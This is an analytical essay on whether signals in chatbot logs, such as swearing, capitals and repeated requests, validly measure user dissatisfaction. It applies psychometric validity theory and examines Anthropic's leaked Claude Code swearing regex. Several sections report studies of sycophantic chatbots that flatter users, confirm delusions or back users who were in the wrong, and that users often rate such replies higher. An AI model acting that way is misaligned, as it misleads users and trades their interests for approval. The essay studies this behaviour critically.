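# Inferring User Dissatisfaction from Interaction Logs: Which Signals Are Valid, and for What

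## What is inferred from the logs, and what would make the inference valid

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents keep logs of the conversations, and many search them for signs that users are unhappy, such as swearing, capital letters, curt replies, repeated requests and users leaving. Each is a signal, an observable feature of the log that someone treats as evidence of a state nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a state, here the user's dissatisfaction, a construct. A detector turns log text into a label or a score. It may be a list of swear words, a statistical model or a prompted language model. If it marks a message or conversation as dissatisfied, that mark is a flag. Whether flags are good evidence of dissatisfaction is a question about measurement, and psychologists developed most of the terms for it decades ago, for personality tests and school examinations.

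The text of a log may not show whether the user was satisfied. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that totals spending by month, and the chatbot supplies one that is three lines long. The user writes "Damn, that's long," and then "NOW THE SAME FOR TRAVEL". After the second formula the user writes "fine", and the log ends. The user may have been put off by a clumsy formula, then impatient, then resigned, and finally added up the column by hand. Or the user may have been content, with "damn" expressing admiration, caps lock still on from typing the spreadsheet's headings, and "fine" meaning that the totals came out right.

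The log of that conversation would hold the messages and their times, perhaps a record of edits, and a rating if the user gave one. It would not hold the user's tone of voice or facial expression, the purpose behind the request, or what happened afterwards, including whether the totals turned out to be right. Voice and face can mislead too. *Detecting Driver Frustration from Audio and Video in the Wild*, by Abdić and Fridman, shows two drivers using a voice-based navigation system. The one who looks frustrated reported a frustration level of 1 out of 10, and the one who looks calm reported 9. Abdić and Fridman chose the pair to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often appearances mislead.

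Explicit feedback is an answer the user gives when asked, such as a thumbs-down or a survey rating. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from what the user says or does without being asked. Companies use implicit feedback because few users answer when asked. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a study of Amazon's Alexa, calls explicit feedback during a conversation "intrusive and sparse" and adds that asking for it may itself cause dissatisfaction. The few users who answer may also be unrepresentative, since a user who has given up has little reason to fill in a form. Checking whether the system completed the task can't fully replace asking, because, as Bodigutla et al. point out, it requires knowing the user's goal in advance and misses frustration along the way.

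Inferring user satisfaction from logs predates today's chatbots. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. An evaluator surveys some users, then uses linear regression to fit their satisfaction ratings to a formula, performance = α·N(success) − Σ wᵢ·N(costᵢ). The costs include the number of turns or repairs, N puts every quantity on a common scale, and the regression supplies the weights α and wᵢ. Walker and colleagues wrote that ratings then "no longer need to be collected", but warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks. *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* (Ang, Dhillon and colleagues, 2002) looked for irritation in 837 telephone dialogues about imaginary air travel. Pitch, timing and repeated requests together separated annoyed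 or frustrated utterances from the rest with 75.2 percent accuracy, compared with 65.6 percent for words alone. The word model only counted short word sequences, so a current language model may do better. In web search, *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data* (Joachims, 2002) trained a ranking on users' clicks instead of expert judgements. For one group of users, it beat Google after a couple of hundred training examples. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims) later used the way people reword a search that has not satisfied them, which is similar to repeating a request in a chat.

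### Construct validity

Agreement with thumbs-down ratings is not enough to validate a detector of user dissatisfaction, because the ratings may be no better a measure than the detector. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the general problem. Some tests can be checked directly against the thing of interest. An employer who uses a block-sorting test to predict job performance, for example, can wait and look at job performance. A construct like anxiety has no such criterion, and the available standards may be no better than the test. The paper gives the example of a test of "compulsive rigidity" that counts dots on a patient's drawing and is checked against a psychiatrist's rating. When questioned, the psychiatrist turns out to have rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which isn't clearly better evidence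 than the dots. A thumbs-down has a similar weakness, since satisfied users can press it by mistake and dissatisfied users can leave without pressing anything.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a construct, for a stated use. Cronbach and Meehl recommend stating what the construct should be related to, deriving predictions from this, and testing them. The more varied the successful predictions, the harder it is to explain the scores another way. When a prediction fails, the problem may be the detector, the account of dissatisfaction behind the prediction, or the study. A measure can also become more accurate than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch, but they now trust thermometers more than touch. A detector that began by imitating thumbs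 ratings could likewise become a better measure than the ratings, but showing this would require tests that don't depend on them.

Agreement between two measures is not enough to show that either is valid. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require both convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same construct, and discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement with measures of different constructs. In data on schoolchildren from 1934 that they reprint, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test, so the ratings mostly reflected the method of rating.

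If one language model scores the same transcripts for dissatisfaction, rudeness and urgency, the three scores may rise and fall together because heated wording drives all of them. The Alexa study has a milder version of this problem. Bodigutla and colleagues told their annotators to use the user's follow-up, such as an expression of frustration or a rephrased request, when rating each response. Their model also took rephrasing as an input, and *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the study, lists it among the ten most important sets of features. The model's correlation of about 0.79 with the annotators is therefore partly due to both using rephrasing as evidence. The annotators' correlation of 0.76 with the users' own ratings is better evidence of convergence, although it comes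 from eight people pursuing goals the researchers had set.

All of this concerns what a score means. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such" and belongs to the interpretation of the scores and the actions people base on them. Messick applies the principle to any means of observing behaviour, which takes in chat logs, and names two ways for an interpretation to go wrong:

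- Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow. A list of swear words misses every polite complaint.
- Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else moves the score. The same list flags cheerful people who swear.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate a minimum for the second kind of error. If a score correlates 0.40 with something outside the construct, then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant. Someone could do this for a swearing score by correlating it with how often the same people swear in conversations they rated highly.

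The current professional standards for testing in the United States also tie validity to use. According to *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), they define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting scores in a particular way for a proposed use. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) adds that bolder claims need more support, and that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use. Suppose an engineer reads fifty flagged conversations a week to look for bugs. If half the flags are wrong, the engineer loses some time. If the company uses the same flags to announce that users are happier since the last release, it needs evidence that the detector's errors stayed the same across the release. To say that the chatbot harmed the flagged users, it would need a different kind of evidence. *Validity Semantics in Educational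 and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) describes a rival camp that treats validity as a property of the instrument. The dispute changes little for someone building a detector, because either camp would want to know whether dissatisfaction produces the flags. Still, it is good practice to name the use first, because the use determines how much evidence is enough.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*, where they argue that people in the field tend to confuse a construct with its proxy. One of their examples is American software that selects patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. Black patients with the same needs had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and in one such system only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black.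 Complaints in a chat log could fail in a similar way, because a user who expects nothing from complaining won't complain, however poor the answers. This is one reason to test for measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same level of the construct in every group and at every time.

Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence into seven kinds. The examples here apply them to a detector of dissatisfaction.

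| Kind of validity | Question | Example of supporting evidence from chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Most flagged conversations in a random sample read like unhappy ones. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The detector uses behaviour as well as words, since some unhappy users leave in silence. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | Flagged users give lower ratings in a separate survey. |
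| Discriminant | Does it stay apart from measures of other things? | Scores are no higher for contented users who type in capitals out of habit. |
| Predictive | Does it forecast relevant facts that played no part in the score? | Flagged users cancel their subscriptions more often the following month. |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already believe about the construct? | Users who get wrong answers have higher scores than users who get right ones. |
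| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sending flagged users to human staff does not teach everyone else to swear for attention. |

They treat validity as a matter of degree, so no row in the table settles whether a measure is valid. They warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. Two keyword lists that agree with each other are a fair example. They also ask for test–retest reliability, meaning that scores stay the same when the construct has not changed. For a detector built on a language model, the simplest check is to score the same transcript twice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges, which is how such a detector is used.

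Two older methods suit chat logs especially well. Cronbach and Meehl recommend deliberately changing the conditions and seeing how the score responds. A chatbot company can do this more easily than most psychologists could. It can slow the replies for a random share of consenting testers and see whether flags become more common. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend studying the process behind a response, which in the spreadsheet conversation would mean asking the user, soon afterwards, what "fine" meant.

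### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose someone has done this work for 1,000 conversations and found that the user was dissatisfied in 100 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User dissatisfied | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| User not dissatisfied | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that are dissatisfied, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent. Recall is the share of dissatisfied conversations that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. Specificity is the share of the other conversations that it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are dissatisfied, here only 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. The detector classifies 870 conversations correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly, so overall accuracy is a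 poor measure when dissatisfied users are a minority.

Precision also depends on prevalence. If only 20 of the 1,000 users had been dissatisfied, the same recall and specificity would give 12 correct flags and 98 false ones, and precision would drop to 11 percent. Ang and colleagues, for example, weighted their test to simulate equal numbers of irritated and other utterances, and their 75.2 percent applies to that even split. In their recordings, about 9 percent of the annotators' labels on actual speech were for annoyance or frustration. If recall and specificity were both 75.2 percent, a detector working at that prevalence would have a precision of about 23 percent. Real travellers might have been angrier, since the study's participants had no actual flights to catch.

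The detector's output gives the columns of such a table, but the rows have to come from human annotators, who disagree with each other. Kappa measures their agreement, corrected for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is complete. Two annotators who each mark a random tenth of conversations as unhappy would agree on 82 percent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

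Ang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.47 among annotators who could hear the callers, and further training did not raise it. Many of the utterances were just "Yes" or "No", and the annotators found irritation hard to judge in them. The purpose of a request can be even harder to identify. When Bodigutla and colleagues had annotators mark the points where an Alexa user turned to a new and unrelated goal, kappa was 0.16. Annotators who cannot agree on where a new goal begins will also struggle to agree on whether a user is repeating a request or making a new one.

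## Deciding what to measure: dissatisfaction, frustration or harm

Annotators also disagree when nobody has told them exactly what to look for, and "Is this user unhappy?" is too vague a question. In another invented conversation, an airline has cancelled a user's flight. The user tells a chatbot that the airline's claim form is "a bloody joke" and asks for a letter claiming compensation. The chatbot addresses the letter to the wrong airline. The user writes "no, the other one", gets a corrected letter, replies "brilliant, way better than I expected" and leaves. The letter asks for €250, but the airline's rules entitled the user to €400. The airline pays what the letter asks for without comment, and the user never finds out that they were owed more.

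This user was angry with the airline, had one small complaint about the chatbot, and left delighted, but lost €150. Whether the conversation counts as a failure depends on four decisions that must come before choosing any signal: what the unhappiness is about, how much of the log gets a single label, when the user's opinion counts, and whether the construct is an emotion or a judgement.

### Target, unit and moment

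Users may be unhappy with a particular response, the product in general, a refusal, or their own situation, such as a cancelled flight. A company would want to respond to each of these differently. If the chatbot addresses a letter to the wrong airline, that is a bug to fix. The company may have intended a refusal, even if it annoys the user. Anger at an airline doesn't call for any change to the chatbot, and a detector that counts it will show more dissatisfaction when snowstorms cancel flights, even if the chatbot works as well as before.

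The unit of measurement can be a message, a conversation or a user. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) describe a detector that their company, Telepathy Labs, ran on its automated booking and reception system. It searched what the user said for profanity, insults and other negative words, and marked the whole conversation as frustrated if it found a single match. This rule is more likely to falsely flag long conversations than short ones. If each user message has an independent 2 percent chance of matching for reasons unrelated to frustration, a conversation with 4 user messages has an 8 percent chance of a false flag, and one with 20 has a 33 percent chance.

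Labels for single responses don't simply add up to a label for the conversation either. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, had crowd workers rate 200 dialogues about film recommendations and 600 individual responses from them. Satisfaction with a single response correlated most strongly with relevance (0.61). Satisfaction with a whole dialogue correlated with whether the recommendations had aroused interest in a new film (0.62) and whether the dialogue had completed the task (0.60). The raters had not taken part in the dialogues, so these figures describe what readers think satisfies people. Still, the flight conversation fits this pattern, since it had one bad response but ended well.

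Dissatisfaction also depends on when it is measured. The flight user was annoyed for one message, pleased at the end, and would be annoyed again on reading the airline's rules. No single one of these reactions is the user's true opinion. A company that wants to know whether people will come back could reasonably measure how they feel when they leave. If it wants to know whether its letters work, it has to ask users again after the airline has replied, which is usually after the log has ended.

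### Emotion or judgement

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues treat frustration as an emotion that arises when an obstacle stops someone from satisfying a need. They cite the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, but his *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989) defines frustration slightly differently, as the interference that stops people from reaching a goal they expected to reach. This interference produces an inclination to aggression only to the degree that it makes them feel bad. Logs often show that a booking failed without showing whether the user felt bad about it. A detector of failed bookings would therefore find frustration in Berkowitz's sense but provide only weak evidence about users' emotions.

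Obstacles and anger are also only loosely connected. According to *Chapter 9*, a textbook chapter on anger, people can be frustrated without showing anger, and Berkowitz holds that anger doesn't require a blocked goal, since unpleasant feelings alone can make it more likely. For example, a user with a headache may swear at a chatbot that has made no mistakes.

Research on satisfaction comes largely from marketing, and it starts from expectations. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) models a consumer's satisfaction as a function of what the person expected and how far the experience turned out better or worse than that, which is called disconfirmation. A two-stage field study of flu vaccination supported the model for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. On this account satisfaction is a judgement, and people can make it calmly.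 Someone who types "thanks, but that's not what I need" is dissatisfied but may feel no frustration. Frustration can also precede satisfaction, as it may when a user swears through an hour of debugging and then gets the program to run.

Expectations are an awkward standard, though, because people who expect a useless chatbot and get one are unlikely to be satisfied, according to TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a reference page on Oliver's model. Researchers have therefore proposed other standards, including what people desire, what they consider ideal or fair, and what they have experienced before. Siro and colleagues use a definition from information retrieval, in which satisfaction means fulfilling the user's goal. Someone who gets a good answer could be satisfied by one of these standards and dissatisfied by another.

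For chat logs, dissatisfaction can be defined as the user's judgement that a response, conversation or product fell short of their standard for it. Frustration is the unpleasant feeling people have when something keeps them from a goal. Harm is a loss to someone's interests, such as their money, health, relationships or grasp of the facts, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Unlike dissatisfaction and frustration, harm isn't a state of mind, so people can be harmed without noticing. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user.

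Applied to the flight conversation, these definitions give different answers:

| Definition | Does the conversation count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration from any cause, at any point | Yes, from the first message | The airline's form stood between the user and the money. |
| Dissatisfaction with at least one response | Yes, from the second message | The first letter went to the wrong airline. |
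| Dissatisfaction with the conversation as a whole, judged at the end | No | The user got more than they expected. |
| Harm, compared with a correct letter | Yes, but the log alone doesn't show it | The user lost €150. |

The labels in the top two rows match only by coincidence, since they are based on different messages and attribute the fault to different sources. If the definition of frustration required the chatbot to be the cause, the frustration label would probably change to "no", because "no, the other one" is a correction that shows no obvious feeling. Whether the user was harmed depends on the comparison. They ended up €150 worse off than with a correct letter, but €250 better off than if they had given up on the form.

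### Pleased and harmed, annoyed and unharmed

Since harm isn't a state of mind, it can occur with or without displeasure:

| | User pleased | User annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | A chatbot assures someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. | A booking system loses an urgent medical appointment. |
| Not harmed | A chatbot supplies a spreadsheet formula that works. | A chatbot refuses to help someone read their partner's private messages. |

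Even an accurate detector of dissatisfaction directly separates only dissatisfied users from satisfied ones. It would also separate harmed users from unharmed ones if harmed users were usually annoyed and unharmed users were usually pleased, but there is now a fair amount of evidence against assuming that.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to study a kind of harm it calls situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to disempowerment. It classed disempowerment as actualised only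 if the transcript contained signs that it had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

The study used 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out the irrelevant ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when the chatbot confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Actualised distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018 percent. Potential harm of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

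To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether in beliefs, value judgements or actions, had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole. The share was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had made judgements or taken actions that did not fit their values.

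The results for actualised harm partly reflect how the researchers detected it. The signs that a user had adopted a false belief included grateful remarks like "you've opened my eyes", while the signs of a distorted action included regretful ones like "I regretted it instantly". We would expect grateful users to give better ratings than regretful ones. This problem affects the result for potentially distorted beliefs less, because those grades mostly describe what the chatbot wrote. But people choose whether to rate conversations, and it would take an experiment to find out how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

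*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in the dispute to be in the wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take either the participant's side or the opposite side.

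| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed human | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The table gives the effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. In the live chat they also trusted the flattering chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 percent higher. When the participants with imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. Flattery like this also occurs in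 existing models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 commercial and open models, which took the user's side in 51 percent of forum disputes where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

These experiments are good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less likely to apologise. They are less clear evidence of harm, especially in the live chat. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It may therefore have produced some of the gap by making blameless people feel guilty. It is also not very surprising that people rated a chatbot that defended them higher than one that condemned them. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, because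 participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, most of its 1,364 participants discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. After each session, users of the flattering chatbot felt better and rated the conversation as more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But over the three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, but ratings of individual sessions would not have revealed it. When another 500 people were offered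 a choice of the three chatbots, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, however, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did.

There is also evidence that flattering advice can help. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest and how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI model or didn't, and then decided. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Chatting narrowed the gap between people who began on opposite sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with not chatting, although 82 percent of 249 researchers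 surveyed predicted that the gap would widen, as it should if flattery entrenches people. Chatting also made answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. A version of the model instructed to flatter more narrowed the gap less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. So people don't always reward flattery, and too much may put them off.

The two sets of results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Flattering advice could be worse than candid advice and still better than none, just as the €250 letter was worse than a correct letter but better than no letter. The decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied were also mostly economic, and people may be easier to mislead about their own quarrels. The evidence does not support treating approval as a sign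 that no harm occurred, or treating every flattering answer as harmful.

The opposite case, a user who is annoyed but unharmed, is easiest to see in refusals. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to read their partner's messages in secret. The chatbot refuses, and the user swears, repeats the request in capitals and leaves. The log now contains several accurate signals of dissatisfaction, but the user has lost nothing they were entitled to, and the partner is better off. A polite explanation might not have prevented the anger. Berkowitz concludes that frustrations can create aggressive inclinations even when they are neither arbitrary nor aimed at the person. Refusing can also be appropriate when a user asks a chatbot to settle a moral question for them. Sharma and colleagues count refusing, or turning the user back to their own values, among the replies that avoid disempowerment, though a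 user who wanted a straight answer may well find that irritating.

If a company chose between two versions of a chatbot by counting flags, it could therefore pick the one that helps people spy on their partners. But some refusals are wrong. For example, refusing to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller could harm a patient. The nurse and the jealous partner might both get angry, so anger doesn't show whether a refusal was right. A reviewer could instead judge each refusal after seeing the request and the reply, but before seeing how the user reacted.

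### What complaints can reveal about harm

Complaints can still help find harm, because some harms are hard for the user to miss. In the booking conversations that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied, a failed task could have real consequences, such as leaving the user without an appointment, which the user was likely to notice. The users who sent messages drafted by Claude and then wrote that they regretted it also noticed the harm. Sharma and colleagues learned from these users' complaints that something had gone wrong.

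Complaints also arrive early. A user who spots an invented legal citation may object within seconds, whereas a court might take months to notice. A complaint can also expose a problem that nobody at the company had thought to test for. Flattery is an example, and complaints about it preceded OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes users' posts about ChatGPT, and some of the posts connect its flattery with serious consequences in real life. Other users disagreed. When one worried about a woman whom ChatGPT had only flattered during her divorce, another replied that the validation had brought "real positive outcomes" for her. Posts like these can show that a harm is worth investigating, but not how common it is.

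Users can complain only about harms they notice, and some of the worst harms are hard for the person affected to notice. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the users who had acted on false beliefs went on believing them. A cluster of complaints about wrong doses is a good reason to check the doses at once, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the doses are right.

### Writing the definition down

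A written definition should be specific enough that two people who have never met would usually give a conversation the same label. It should cover:

- **Use.** What someone will do with the labels.
- **Target.** What the user must be unhappy about, and what to do with refusals and with anger at third parties.
- **Unit and moment.** Whether the label belongs to a message, a conversation or a user, and when the user's opinion counts.
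- **State.** Whether the construct is a feeling or a judgement and, for a judgement, the standard the user is applying.
- **Doubtful cases.** Examples of jokes, habitual swearing and one-word replies, with a label for cases the text can't settle.

For an engineer who reads fifty conversations a week looking for bugs, the definition might read: "A conversation is labeled 'dissatisfied' if, when it ended, the user judged that the chatbot's answers as a whole fell short of what the user needed. Swearing alone is not enough, and anger at other people or events does not count. Displeasure at a refusal gets its own label. If the text supports more than one reading, the label is 'cannot tell'." Under this definition, the flight conversation is not labeled "dissatisfied", and the spreadsheet conversation that ended in "fine" is labeled "cannot tell".

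If the company also wants to measure harm, it needs a separate definition that states which losses count, who might bear them and what they are measured against. It will usually also need evidence from outside the log. To find the missing €150, for example, someone would have to check the letter against the airline's rules.

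## Reading swearing and insults

Swearing is probably the first sign of unhappiness anyone would look for, and in spring 2026 it emerged that Anthropic was counting it. On 31 March the company accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its AI coding assistant. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026) reports that the installation package contained a file with the full, readable source, and that developers copied it widely before the package disappeared.

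### The Claude Code pattern

Part of that code is a regular expression, which is a pattern that a program compares with text. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) reproduces it. It matches:

- the abbreviations "ffs", "omfg", "wth" and "wtf"
- the words "awful", "horrible", "dumbass", "shit", "shitty" and "shittiest"
- "fucking" or "fuckin", but only directly before "broken", "useless", "terrible", "awful" or "horrible"
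- phrases such as "this sucks", "so frustrating", "damn it", "pissed off", "screw you", "fuck you", "what the hell" and "piece of junk"

Programmers discussing the code on Hacker News found that it converts each message to lower case before matching, so "WTF" counts, and that it matches only whole words, so "offset" doesn't count although it contains "ffs". If anything matches, Claude Code logs isNegative as true. It logs a second value, isKeepGoing, when the user has merely told it to continue. In the line of code one commenter quotes, isNegative is only true or false, so an analyst couldn't tell from it which phrase had matched.

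A match reportedly doesn't affect the replies. According to Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, Rahat Chowdhury, a developer who examined the code, wrote that it only sends the value to Anthropic's analytics. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied that this was "one of the signals we use" to tell whether people were having a good experience, and that the team put it on a dashboard and called it the "f***s" chart. In an interview for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Kim called it a "product health metric" that shows whether frustration is rising or falling between releases. Kim also pointed out that a regular expression costs practically nothing to run, whereas having a model read every message would be expensive, though many people found it funny that a language model company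 would use such an old technique.

Chowdhury also found a fuller classification of moods that applies only to Anthropic's employees. An employee who seems frustrated gets a prompt to share the transcript. This is a much less demanding use of a detector than charting its flags. The employee can dismiss a false flag with a click, and a correct one can bring a first-hand report, which a chart doesn't provide. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also speaking to Scientific American, warned that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product. Users might object to that on privacy grounds. It is also a validity problem because, as Kane argued, each use needs its own evidence.

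### Eight messages

Anyone can run the published pattern by hand. Suppose that a message counts as dissatisfied if the user, when sending it, judged that Claude Code's work had fallen short. Here are eight invented messages:

| Message | Matching text | Dissatisfied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wtf, it passed every test first time" | "wtf" | No | False flag |
| "that's fucking brilliant" | None | No | Correctly left alone |
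| "Found the bug, I put it there myself. Screw you, yesterday-me." | "screw you" | No | False flag |
| "Write a horrible villain for my game. He should own a cat." | "horrible" | No | False flag |
| "Sort these hotel reviews by topic: 'Awful breakfast.' 'Lovely pool.'" | "awful" | No | False flag |
| "That's the third time you've edited the wrong file. Please reread my instructions." | None | Yes | Miss |
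| "What the actual fuck, you deleted my tests" | None | Yes | Miss |
| "This is fucking useless, the login page is down again" | "fucking useless" | Yes | Hit |

The pattern flags five messages and is right about one, so its precision is 20 percent. It finds one of the three dissatisfied users, so its recall is 33 percent. These figures don't predict how the pattern would do on real logs, because the messages are there to show different kinds of error. Most real messages to a coding assistant contain no strong language.

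Some of the errors come from choices in the pattern. It doesn't flag "fucking brilliant", because "fucking" only counts before a word of complaint, but it flags "wtf" in any context. "Horrible" and "awful" count by themselves, while "useless" and "terrible" count only after "fucking", so the pattern ignores "this is useless" and flags the villain example. It would also have ignored the earlier examples of the user who wrote "Damn, that's long" and the user who called an airline's form "a bloody joke". Ignoring the airline complaint is correct, since the anger had nothing to do with the chatbot, but the pattern would do so only because its list has no British swear words.

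Adding words to the pattern has limited benefit. If it matched every use of "fuck" and "fucking", it would catch the user whose tests were deleted, but it would also flag the delighted user. Recall would rise to 67 percent, with precision at 29 percent, and the pattern would still miss the polite complaint.

We don't know how many negative messages the pattern misses in practice. Commenters on Hacker News said that it catches 75 to 80 percent of them, or 90, or 99, and one commenter collected these estimates to show that nobody knew. A different keyword list, which Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested at Telepathy Labs for a different product, had a recall of 1 percent. Another commenter argued that a list doesn't need to be complete if a company only wants to know which of two versions gets more abuse. That works only if the list makes errors at the same rate for both versions. If one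 version attracts more novelists, for example, more of its matches will be harmless phrases like "horrible villain".

### Why people swear

The larger difficulty is that people swear for several reasons. In *The Pragmatics of Swearing*, Jay and Janschewitz (2008) argue that the main purpose of swearing is to express emotion, especially anger and frustration. This is the best reason to count swear words at all. But when they asked native and non-native English speakers to rate how offensive and how likely swearing was in imagined scenes, the ratings depended on the word, the setting and the relationship between speaker and listener.

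In *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих*, a popular article in Russian, Копылова suggests that people are rude to chatbots partly because they regard them as machines, like a washing machine that nobody greets or thanks. If that's right, it takes less anger to swear at a chatbot than at a person, so the same word is weaker evidence of a serious complaint. A company also couldn't assume that results from recorded calls to human staff apply to chatbots.

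People also swear for emphasis ("this has to be damn fast"), to be funny, to be friendly ("right, let's fix this shit"), and out of habit. Anthropic's chart would count the friendly example as negative, along with a request to tidy "the folder with all my shit in it", where "shit" means little more than "things".

*Why Swear?* (Holgate et al., 2018) sorts vulgar words by how they are used. Annotators read 7,800 tweets and assigned every vulgar word to one of six categories: aggression, emotion, emphasis, group identity, an auxiliary use that is roughly a manner of speaking, and uses that weren't vulgar in context. Only aggression clearly implies hostility, and its target may be a third party, such as a football referee. The researchers then trained a model to predict the category from the surrounding words. It reached a macro F1 of 67.4 out of 100, where F1 combines precision and recall and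 the macro score averages it over the six categories. The surrounding words therefore contain a good deal of information about why someone swore, which is lost in a keyword list. A current language model would probably do better. The categories may occur in different proportions in chat logs, because people write tweets for other people and may have less reason to signal group identity to a coding assistant.

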